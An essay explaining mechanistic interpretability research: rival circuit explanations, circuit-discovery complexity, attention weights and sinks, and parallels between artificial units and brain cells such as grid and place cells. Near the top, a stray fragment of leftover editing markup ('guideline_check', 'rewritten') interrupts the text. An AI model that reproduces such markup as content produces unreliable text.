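Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (one input but not both). They tried every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label the units in each sub-network as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8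 ways per sub-network, and 45,543 in total.

A single unit can fit more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, *A* and *B*, that are each 0 or 1. Its activation is 0 if neither is on, 1 if one is on, and 2 if both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes *A* OR *B*, but if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes *A* AND *B*. We then have to label later units consistently with the threshold we chose, which is often possible.

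Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tried two:

- (*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*)
- (*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*)

For each intermediate step of an algorithm, such as *A* OR *B*, the researchers looked for a group of units that could represent it. They then copied those units' activations from one run to another and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network followed the algorithm. They found 159 arrangements that passed every test, and these covered both algorithms, so two different accounts of how the network works passed a strict causal test.

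In similar experiments, the median number of labelled circuits grew from 38 for networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. No network had exactly one. McCulloch and Pitts had noted that knowing a system's behaviour is not enough to determine its wiring. In these experiments, the researchers could not determine a unique description even though they knew all the wiring.

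The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues included every sub-network that worked, so adding an idle connection to one could produce another. "Exclusive or" also has only four input combinations, so there are few cases in which rival explanations could lead to different predictions. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model uses the same weights for a huge range of tasks, so it may allow fewer explanations for its size. But it is also vastly larger, which may allow more, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. The researchers still found 3,209 working circuits in part of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

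Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only needs to predict or control a network could accept several. Accepting several works as long as they make the same predictions about the cases that matter. If two circuits fit every test sentence but predict different behaviour on an unusual prompt, a safety researcher needs to know which is right.

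### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Even if there were one best circuit, finding it could take too long. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of units, so trying them all is impossible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a method could find circuits without trying every subset.

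They proved that, for many versions of the problem, a method that works quickly on every network is very unlikely to exist. One version asks for a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the full network on a single input. This is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. If the circuit must match the network on every input, computer scientists believe the problem is harder still. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

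By contrast, "gnostic" units, which respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, are easy to find because a computer only has to check each unit in turn. This may be one reason selective units were a natural place to start.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may have regularities that make their circuits easier to find. Finding the shortest route through many stops is also NP-hard, but delivery companies plan good routes every day. Researchers can also translate the single-input problem into one about whether a logical formula can be true, and existing software often works well on such problems.

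Adolfi and colleagues also define a weaker requirement. A "quasi-minimal" circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one unit known to be essential. To find one, researchers can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last unit back. That unit is essential to the resulting circuit. This takes at most one step per unit, but the circuit may still contain many units it does not need.

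Adolfi and colleagues think popular automatic methods, which also remove components one by one, probably find circuits of this kind. This would explain why the results are often useful but vary with the settings. They say hardness "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models", but they are not optimistic that real networks are easy cases, because existing methods often disagree or return circuits that fail on new inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, so researchers would at least know what kind of circuit they had found.

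### The same algorithm in different heads

If circuits were mostly products of researchers' choices, we might expect a circuit found in one model to be of little use in another. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training.

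Individual heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance stayed about the same. Nothing like this happens in the worm, where researchers can expect to find a given neuron in the same place with much the same connections.

The algorithm was more stable than the roles of individual heads. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the models' performance on the "Mary" task depended on each step of the known circuit. The final step, which includes the name movers, accounted for more than 70%, and the other steps generally for more than half. These figures did not change dramatically when heads swapped roles, and they were high in the larger models too.

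The circuits differed somewhat between models. The model with 160 million parameters had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, though others did. One type of head lowers the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia it helped by lowering the score of the wrong name. All the Pythia models learned from the same data. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and a harder task might allow more varied solutions.

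This is good evidence that the "Mary" algorithm is not peculiar to one model. But Tigges and colleagues measured the steps of an algorithm they already knew, so they could not show that no other description would have remained stable. Both of Méloux and colleagues' algorithms for "exclusive or" might also fit a network throughout its training.

These results also suggest that a circuit in a language model describes the function being performed more than the particular components that perform it. The three steps are a better guide to how another model works than the list of 26 heads.

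### What a complete wiring diagram did for the worm

Neuroscientists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of *C. elegans* for decades. Yet Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* states that one cannot predict from the physical connections alone how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

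Part of the reason is that such a diagram doesn't show the strength or sign of each connection. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* explains that anatomy also doesn't reveal how quickly a connection acts, and that chemical signals can change how neurons respond to one another without changing the wiring.

The connectome has still been useful. Emmons used it to divide the nervous system into ten groups of closely connected cells, which correspond to broad kinds of behaviour. To explain how the worm steers towards salt, Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, searched it for paths from the neurons that sense salt to those that move the neck. The wiring narrowed the possibilities, but they found a set of models instead of one.

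A language model's weights are a much better wiring diagram than the worm's connectome because they include the strength and sign of every connection. The connectome's gaps are therefore no reason to expect that reading a model's weights will fail. But attention changes the effective connections between words depending on the text, somewhat as chemical signals change those between neurons in the worm. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read a "connectome" of their replacement model, using connections that do not depend on the prompt. They could follow it for arithmetic, where features for adding 6 and 9 feed into a feature for numbers ending in 5, but found most of it difficult to understand. Neuroscientists who studied a microprocessor also found that having its complete wiring diagram was not enough to understand it.

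### Silencing one side, then both

Neuroscientists often use a wiring diagram to suggest several possible mechanisms and then design experiments to choose between them. Hu and colleagues' example, the mice whose planned movements survived the silencing of one side of the cortex, comes from Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*. The activity on both sides before a movement was compatible with at least three kinds of organisation. Each leads to a different expectation about what should happen after a brief silencing:

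| Organisation | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side maintains the plan by itself | The silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers |
| Each side can maintain the plan and restore the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| Each side needs the other | Both sides lose the plan | Neither side recovers |

Li and colleagues saw recovery after silencing one side but not after silencing both, which fits only the second organisation. Silencing both sides also ruled out some other brain area quickly restoring the plan.

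Hu and colleagues use this experiment to separate the roles of a mechanism's parts from its organisation, or how those roles depend on one another. By that standard, the "Mary" circuit is a partial mechanism in neuroscientists' sense. Wang and colleagues identified parts, tested what many of them do, and showed that the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. They did not establish what the ordinary units contribute, or how the model performs when the search finds a damaging combination of heads.

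Researchers could apply Li and colleagues' design to the duplicate token heads and induction heads, which both supply the position of the first "John". They could remove each group alone and then both together, measuring both the final answer and the position signal that reaches the S-inhibition heads. If the signal remains when either group is removed alone but not when both are removed, each group can replace the other.

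### Borrowing the statistics of brain networks

*A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes borrowing from network neuroscience, which studies the overall pattern of connections in a brain instead of individual circuits. Network neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connectivity. In a model, structural connectivity would be the weights, functional connectivity would be correlations between activations, and effective connectivity would be what changes in one part when a researcher intervenes on another.

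The proposal mainly requires researchers to specify, before they start, which parts of the model count as nodes, how they will measure the connections, how they will treat negative effects, which prompts they will use and what behaviour the result should predict. They also need a null model, a set of random networks that share the basic features of the real one.

One of the proposed statistics measures "small-world" structure, in which the neighbours of a node tend to be connected to each other and most nodes are only a few steps apart:

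*σ* = (*C* / *C*ᵣ) / (*L* / *L*ᵣ)

Here *C* measures how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, *L* is the average number of steps between nodes, and *C*ᵣ and *L*ᵣ are the same quantities in the random networks. If *C* is 0.3 and *C*ᵣ is 0.1, and *L* is 2.2 and *L*ᵣ is 2, then *σ* is 3/1.1, or about 2.7. But if the random networks ignore the order of the layers, part of the difference between them and the model may only reflect that information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones. The proposal therefore requires random networks that preserve layer order and the density of connections.

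It lists eight claims to test, each with a result that would count against it. One claim is that the most connected heads or features connect to each other more than expected by chance, forming a "rich club". That claim fails if random networks show the same pattern, or if the rich club overlaps with the parts that matter most for behaviour no more than expected by chance.

The proposal reports no experiments on transformers. It warns that attention may connect so many parts that some of the statistics become trivial, and that researchers could get almost any answer by adjusting the threshold for what counts as a connection. It recommends a first test on a few model families with one fixed set of prompts. The statistic has to predict the effects of new interventions better than a simple count of components does.

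That last condition matters because the same pattern can occur in very different systems. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* notes that the worm's nervous system shares such features with human brain networks, social networks and the internet. Finding small-world structure in GPT-2 would not by itself help explain how the model chooses "Mary".

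## Do attention weights show what a model attends to?

The heads that copy "Mary" in GPT-2 small put most of their attention on "Mary", which anyone can check by printing the weights. Attention weights are unusually easy to read for something inside a language model, because each one lies between 0 and 1 and software can display them as shading over a text. Since people usually attend to things because they matter, the name "attention" makes it natural to conclude that the darkest words are the ones that mattered to the model's answer.

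### Attention in people and in machines

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines the core of attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. It cites William James, who wrote in the early days of experimental psychology that "everyone knows what attention is," and an article that Hommel and colleagues published more than a century later, titled "No one knows what attention is".

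The clearest examples of attention come from vision. The eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its gaze, so each eye movement selects what to process well. People can also attend to something without looking at it. In a typical experiment, a volunteer stares at a central point while a cue shows where a striped pattern will probably appear. The volunteer judges the pattern's angle less accurately if it appears somewhere else. Neurons whose receptive fields cover the attended place typically fire 20–30% more, even though the image reaching the eye is the same. Attention in this sense serves a task, and the volunteer processes whatever is unattended less well.

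Floridi and Nobre similarly define attention as giving priority to signals relevant to behaviour in the current context. They think the machine-learning sense has so little in common with this that the two may be separate words with the same spelling, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money.

Attention in neural networks was closer to attention in psychology when engineers first borrowed the word. Early translation networks compressed every sentence, whatever its length, into a list of numbers of the same length. Bahdanau and colleagues added an attention mechanism so that the network could draw on different source words for each word it produced. This network had a real bottleneck, and what it needed for the next word determined what passed through. Transformers mostly use attention to update each token's representation with information from other tokens. Lindsay finds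 no obvious top-down control in this, and suggests that its closest counterpart in psychology may be priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school".

A transformer may give words high attention weights because they are relevant to the task. An instruction early in a prompt can change the states of later tokens, and therefore the attention weights computed from them. But the attention mechanism doesn't guarantee that a high weight has this kind of cause.

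### What the weights multiply

An attention head computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

- *Q* contains a "query" for each token, a list of *d* numbers that the head computes from the token's running state.
- *K* contains a "key" for each token, also *d* numbers long, which the head computes from the same state with different weights.
- *QK*ᵀ is a table of scores. To get the score between two tokens, the head multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds the results. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long.
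- The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides by the total for the row.
- *V* contains a "value" for each token, which is the information the head can pass on from it.

The head's output for a token is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Models that generate text from left to right block later tokens, so each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it.

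Suppose that a head is processing the third token of a text, and its scores for the three tokens are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The contributions also depend on the values:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

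The first token has by far the largest weight but makes the smallest contribution. A display of the weights would shade it darkest, although each of the other two tokens adds nearly three times as much to the output. Comparing the lengths of the contributions can also mislead, because length ignores direction. If the second and third values pointed in opposite directions, their contributions would cancel, leaving only the small contribution from the first token.

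The weights also refer to positions in the text, not to the words a reader sees there. After a few layers, the state at "bank" may contain information about "river" from earlier in the sentence. A head that puts a high weight on "bank" may be retrieving that information.

Despite this, researchers have often treated the weights as a measure of importance. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls them "a direct indication" of which parts of the data are most important to a model, but also urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from them. By then, researchers had been arguing for three years about whether the weights show importance.

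### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before transformers. These networks had a single attention step, which combined the states of all the words just before the final prediction.

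If attention weights measure importance, they should agree with other measures of it. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with how much the prediction changed when they deleted each word and how sensitive it was to small changes in each word. They scored agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For film reviews, agreement between attention and sensitivity averaged 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

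Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from "what a waste of time". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output for this review by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave almost the same output, and they concluded that highlighting the attended words can mislead people about why a model made its prediction.

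There were exceptions. When a network predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was because a few words strongly indicated diabetes and the prediction depended on them.

Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the weights offer *an* explanation, and that finding a second doesn't make the first false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the network reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result.

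For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This was harder than adjusting the weights for one text at a time, but it worked to a considerable extent. On film reviews, one such network had quite different weights but was as accurate as the original.

They then tested whether the original weights were better in some other way. They gave each set of weights to a simple model that looks at every word in isolation, and measured how well it classified the reviews (1 is a perfect score). The model scored 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.888 with weights it learned itself. It scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, but only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ from the original. Results on three other tasks were mostly similar, although on one the alternative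 weights did just as well as the original ones.

This is good evidence that the attention mechanism learned during training which words are informative. It is weaker evidence that the original network relied on those words, for the same reason that a successful probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe can extract.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether a task needed attention at all. In sorting news articles into world and business stories, networks with equal weights scored 0.960 and those with learned weights scored 0.964. Shuffling the weights could hardly have mattered on this task, regardless of what attention explains on others.

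Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, whereas a faithful one describes what the network did. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but agree that the alternative weights should concern anyone who wants a single faithful one. Research into how models work needs faithful explanations, so Jain and Wallace's warning still applies there.

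Neither experiment used a transformer. Jain and Wallace blamed the poor agreement on the way recurrent networks mix information from different words before the attention step. Transformers mix information between words in every layer, so there is little reason to expect their attention weights to be easier to interpret.

### Heads that attend to almost nothing

In many transformers, the most heavily weighted token carries hardly any meaning. It is usually the first token of the text, often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers had noticed the pattern in BERT by 2019, and Xiao and colleagues later named such tokens "attention sinks". In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These heads made up 46% of the total in the smallest model,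 with 8 billion parameters, and 78% in the largest, with 405 billion.

A head in Google's Gemma 7B behaves like the worked example. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts nearly all its weight there. Otherwise it puts its weight on the start marker, which has the smallest value vector of any token in the text that Barbero and colleagues examined. In that case, the head adds very little to the running state. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by this mismatch between a large weight and a small contribution.

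The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add cannot set them all to zero. It can get almost the same result by putting the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token suits this because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that no other token can change the first one through attention, because no tokens come before it.

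Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a version of this explanation for a task modelled on heads like the one in Gemma. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If a head put substantial weight on ordinary tokens when there was no trigger, it could output zero only if their values were close to zero, and it would then have nothing to average when the trigger appeared. The weight therefore has to go to the start marker. A model can do the task perfectly without a sink if it replaces softmax with a function that allows every weight to be zero.

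For one-layer models, the proof requires a sink at every position without a trigger, but for deeper models it guarantees only that a sink occurs somewhere. It also doesn't cover models that have another way to turn a head off. To test such models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave some of them gates, which can scale down what attention passes on. When the gates responded to the current state of the text, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 4.5%, and the model predicted text just as well. With gates that could not respond to the text, the share stayed above 40%. This strongly suggests that ordinary transformers use sinks to turn heads off because they lack a better way to do it.

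Researchers disagree more about why models need to turn so many heads off. Barbero and colleagues argue that repeated attention would otherwise blend the tokens' states until they became hard to tell apart. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start marker. But in small models that had always seen the marker during training, removing it almost tripled the prediction error, so some of the spread in Gemma may have occurred because the model was no longer working properly, rather than because it had lost a sink.

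Barbero and colleagues expected models trained on longer texts to need more sinks, and found this in their small models. Sun and colleagues instead think that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words. When they trained a model only on predictions that had at least about 1,000 tokens of preceding text, the share of heads with sinks fell to 13%. If sinks mainly prevented blending in long texts, this model should have needed them more than most.

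Some sinks may also do more than absorb weight. Su and colleagues describe evidence that a sink can add nearly the same vector at every position, like the constant *b* in the formula for a unit. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that sinks carry information about the whole input. The sink also need not be the first token. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a whole text instead of writing from left to right, the sink moves between positions but still has the smallest vector.

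A token that contributes little can still be important, because it takes up weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. If we delete the first token from the worked example, which contributes the least, the softmax shares its weight between the other two, which now get 0.67 and 0.33. Each then contributes 0.67 instead of 0.2. The nearest human equivalent to a head with most of its weight on a sink would be someone who is not paying attention.

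### Where attention patterns help

Attention weights are still part of the computation, and some conclusions from them are safe. If a head gives a position zero weight, it takes nothing directly from that position, although information from there may reach the head through another token. Multiplying each weight by its value vector gives that position's exact contribution to the head's output, as in the table above.

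Attention patterns are also a good source of hypotheses. Bahdanau and colleagues could see from the weights that their translation network drew on earlier or later source words when word order differed between the two languages. In language models, a head that consistently puts its weight on a name just before the model outputs that name may be copying it. A head that puts its weight on the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word may be continuing a repeated phrase. For the "Mary" circuit, Wang and colleagues used such patterns but also calculated what the heads would output and replaced their activations.

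The same approach works for heads that seem to do nothing. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 that puts its weight on the first token in Wikipedia text but spreads it over many tokens in computer code. The pattern suggests that the head is idle on ordinary prose. To test this, they set the head's output to zero, which made no difference to the model's predictions on Wikipedia text but did affect them on code.

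Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, extended this test to 14 models and compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads. On average, they could zero more than 12% of a model's heads, choosing different ones for each input, and keep its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test within one percentage point of the original. Self-repair is unlikely to explain most of this, because the best method chose heads whose outputs were already small. Looking only for a high weight on the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. Some of the missed heads spread their weight over several tokens and would have looked active in a display of attention, but the values they combined were all close to zero.

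## Do the same structures appear in brains and models, and what would that show?

*Zoom In* claimed that different networks learn analogous features and circuits, which Olah and colleagues called universality. In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (80,000 Hours), Olah compared this to the similar anatomies of different animals. He was tempted to think the same features also form in people, and said researchers had already found some of them there.

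Researchers who name a unit in a model after a type of neuron have usually compared only what activates the two. For example, a place cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is in a particular spot, and someone who finds a unit that responds the same way may call it a place cell too. Sharing the name seems reasonable if universality extends to brains, but it may lead the researcher to expect what neuroscientists have learned about place cells to be true of the unit.

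### Edges, curves and blurred backgrounds

The best evidence for universality comes from the early stages of vision. Image classifiers learn edge detectors much like the neurons Hubel and Wiesel found. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that neuroscientists had also found curve detectors in animals before anyone found them in InceptionV1.

That article describes a kind of unit its researchers had not expected. Fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and a smoother pattern on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Each detector's weights connect it to the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. Fine texture excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and coarse texture does the reverse. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections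 to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

The researchers found similar units in three other image networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also speculated that natural vision might use the same cue.

Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported a likely counterpart in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in V1, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to design 20 images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible, while each kept the predicted response to at least 85% of the neuron's strongest predicted response. When the same mice saw these images, the neurons' responses averaged 75% of their response to the single best image.

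Many of the neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part preferred a fixed pattern, and the other responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. In about three quarters of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. In simulated tests, 99.1% of the neurons preferred images with a boundary between two patterns to images with only one, while most simulated versions of Hubel and Wiesel's classic cells preferred a single pattern. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors.

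This is unusually good evidence for universality. The artificial units were described first, so nobody had shaped the description to fit a well-known neuron, and the method used on the mice did not assume any particular kind of pattern. But Ding and colleagues tested the preference for boundaries only on their model of the neurons, and some of that preference could come from the model because it is an image network of the same general type as InceptionV1.

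The match is also inexact. When Ding and colleagues replaced the fixed part of an image with random pieces of photographs, responses fell to 55%, so these neurons respond best to a particular pattern, whereas the units in InceptionV1 respond to coarse texture in general. The weights also show that InceptionV1 uses its detectors to find boundaries, but nobody has shown that mice use these neurons the same way.

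### A unit for Spider-Man

A more striking resemblance appears in the late layers of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In the interview, Olah describes a unit that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to pictures of his written name. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Olah compares these "multimodal neurons" with the Jennifer Aniston neuron and other human concept cells.

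CLIP's training readily explains such units. It rewards the network for matching a picture with the words that accompany it, and pictures of Spider-Man often come with his name. People also learn names alongside faces, but their concept cells are in a region important for memory, and some also respond to spoken names, whereas CLIP doesn't process sound. "Concept cell" may be a fair description of what activates the Spider-Man unit, but it doesn't follow that the unit helps CLIP remember anything.

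### Why a neuron and a unit might look alike

A resemblance could mean that the brain and the network perform the same computation. But they could also have adapted to the same regularities in their input, or the researcher could have searched through so many units that some were bound to match. Different controls help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | Useful control |
|---|---|
| Shared computation | Intervene on the matching parts in both systems and compare what changes |
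| Shared statistics of the input | Train networks on the same input for different tasks, and on different input for the same task |
| A search for matching units | Apply the same criteria to untrained networks, then retest the selected units on new stimuli |

The input affects whether a system learns edge detectors. Olshausen and Field's program learned edge-like patterns from photographs without having to recognise anything, so finding edge detectors in both a classifier and an animal is weak evidence that the two recognise objects in the same way.

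Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, ask a similar question about the brain's selective responses to faces, bodies and places. This selectivity may arise because people use these categories for different purposes, such as social life and navigation, or seeing natural images may be enough to produce it. Researchers can't control everything a child sees to test this, but they can control the images used to train a network.

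Researchers need to intervene to test whether a brain and a model share a computation. For example, suppressing face neurons makes monkeys worse at telling male faces from female ones. If a network's face units do the same job, removing them should harm that judgement more than equally difficult judgements about other objects. Hu and colleagues recommend treating a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the outside world, because "correspondence cannot be assumed".

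### Grid cells and the choice of target

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists have credited grid cells with path integration, working out where you are from your own movements. *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, in Nautilus, gives the example of tracking your position as you take five steps forward, turn left and walk another 15 steps.

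*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported that networks trained to keep track of their location, a task called path integration, developed grid-like units. Researchers at DeepMind reported similar units the same year. One might infer from these results that grid cells in the brain are probably for path integration. The subtitle of *NeuroAI*, a 2023 commentary by Frey, Mathis and Mathis, puts this as a question: "If grid cells are the answer, is path integration the question?"

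In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much the grids depended on the researchers' other choices. In many of these studies, the network had to output the activity of simulated place cells, which the researchers had designed, instead of its coordinates. Networks learned path integration with many kinds of target, but grid-like units appeared only with a narrow range of them. Each simulated place cell had to be active in a single region, all of these regions had to be about the same size, and activity had to dip below its usual level around each one. Real place cells are much more varied.

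Some mathematics helps to explain why the dip matters. We can describe any pattern as a sum of waves. For a smooth bump of width *σ*, the strength of each wave is proportional to

exp(−*σ*²*k*²/2)

Here exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets, and *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength. The strength is greatest when *k* is 0, so no repeating distance stands out. We can create a dip by subtracting a wider bump, which changes the strength to

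exp(−*σ*₁²*k*²/2) − exp(−*σ*₂²*k*²/2)

This is 0 when *k* is 0, rises to a peak and then falls. If the second bump is twice as wide as the first, the strongest wave repeats about every 6.5*σ*₁. With a *σ*₁ of 10 cm, the targets favour units whose activity repeats about every 65 cm. The researchers therefore influence the spacing of the grid when they choose the width of the bumps.

Path integration may still be essential to grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review theories of what grid cells are for in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and conclude that the cells serve path integration. Real grid cells come in several modules, each with its own spacing. They find that theories produce several modules only if they require path integration and have a nonlinear objective. Path integration could therefore be necessary for a realistic grid but not sufficient. But a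 network's grid-like units are poor evidence for either claim if the network learned from targets that favour a grid.

Brains and networks may also acquire their grids differently. Because a grid repeats, the combined activity of a module returns to its starting state when the animal moves by one grid spacing. The module's possible states therefore form a closed surface shaped like a doughnut. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports this structure in ten-day-old rat pups, before their eyes and ears open and before they explore. Pups don't need to learn the structure by moving around, whereas the artificial networks developed their grids while training on simulated movement. Evolution may have given rats some of the structure that networks acquire through training, so finding the same structure in both does not show that it arose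 in the same way.

### Place cells in a network that has learned nothing

The most direct way to test whether a search finds spurious matches is to run it on a system that has no reason to contain the structure. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love did this for several kinds of neuron that neuroscientists associate with navigation. They built a virtual room, recorded 24 views from each of 289 positions, and showed these views to networks designed to recognise objects, including untrained versions with random weights.

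Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, for head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a particular way) or for border cells (which fire near walls). Even untrained networks contained such units. This can happen without training because nearby positions have similar views, so a unit that responds to any feature of a view will often be more active in one part of the room.

Luo, Mok and Love also trained simple decoders to work out position, direction and distance from the nearest wall. When they excluded the units that most resembled the relevant cell type and retrained the decoder, it made little difference, no more than when they excluded random units. This shows only that the information was available elsewhere in the network. No network had to navigate, so the experiment did not test whether navigation is possible without such units.

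The paper's reviewers raised this objection and several others. Rodents' place cells and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, when a purely visual network would have nothing to respond to. Most of the network's place-like units also depended on which way the camera was facing, unlike many real place cells. The study also found no grid cells, so it does not show that they too appear without training.

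Luo, Mok and Love replied that their networks were a null model, meant to show what the usual criteria would pick out in a system with no spatial purpose. Their result is a good reason not to rely on those criteria alone. But to conclude that real place cells are equally unimportant, they would need to show that real cells do no better than the null model on more demanding tests.

One reviewer also pointed out that "place cell" describes when a cell fires and doesn't necessarily imply anything about its function. In that sense, the term fits some units in an untrained network.

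If an untrained network has the same structure as a brain, the resemblance may still be meaningful. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks*, a 2025 preprint, proposes that random connections could help explain place cells in real animals. If so, an untrained network might resemble the hippocampus partly because both have random connections. The untrained control would still show that the resemblance doesn't require learning.

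### The same category, a different response

Researchers also borrow names from brain imaging. In *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, for example, Lu and Wang (2025) used a brain-imaging localiser to label units as selective for faces, bodies, places or words. The label identifies the category a unit responds to most strongly on average, but two face-selective units can still respond very differently to individual pictures.

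In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity in artificial networks*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) found face-, body- and scene-selective units in trained networks of every type they examined, and confirmed the units' preferences on new images. They counted a unit as face-selective only if it responded much more strongly to faces than to each of five other kinds of image. None of the 20 untrained networks had units that met the same standard. Some did have units that met a looser standard, but those units' preferences did not hold up consistently on new images. Unlike the place-like units, these category-selective units therefore seem to depend on training.

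Dipani and Ratan Murty then compared 35 trained networks with brain scans of eight people who had all seen the same 515 photographs. They averaged the activity in each person's face area for every photograph, and did the same for the body and place areas. Because brain scans are noisy, they corrected the correlation between two sets of responses, *r*₁₂, by dividing it by a measure of how reliable each set was:

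corrected correlation = *r*₁₂ / √(*r*₁₁ × *r*₂₂)

Here *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂ measure how consistently each system responds when shown the same photographs again. If two people's responses have a correlation of 0.6 and each person's reliability is 0.64, the corrected correlation is about 0.94. A network always gives the same response to the same photograph, so its reliability is 1.

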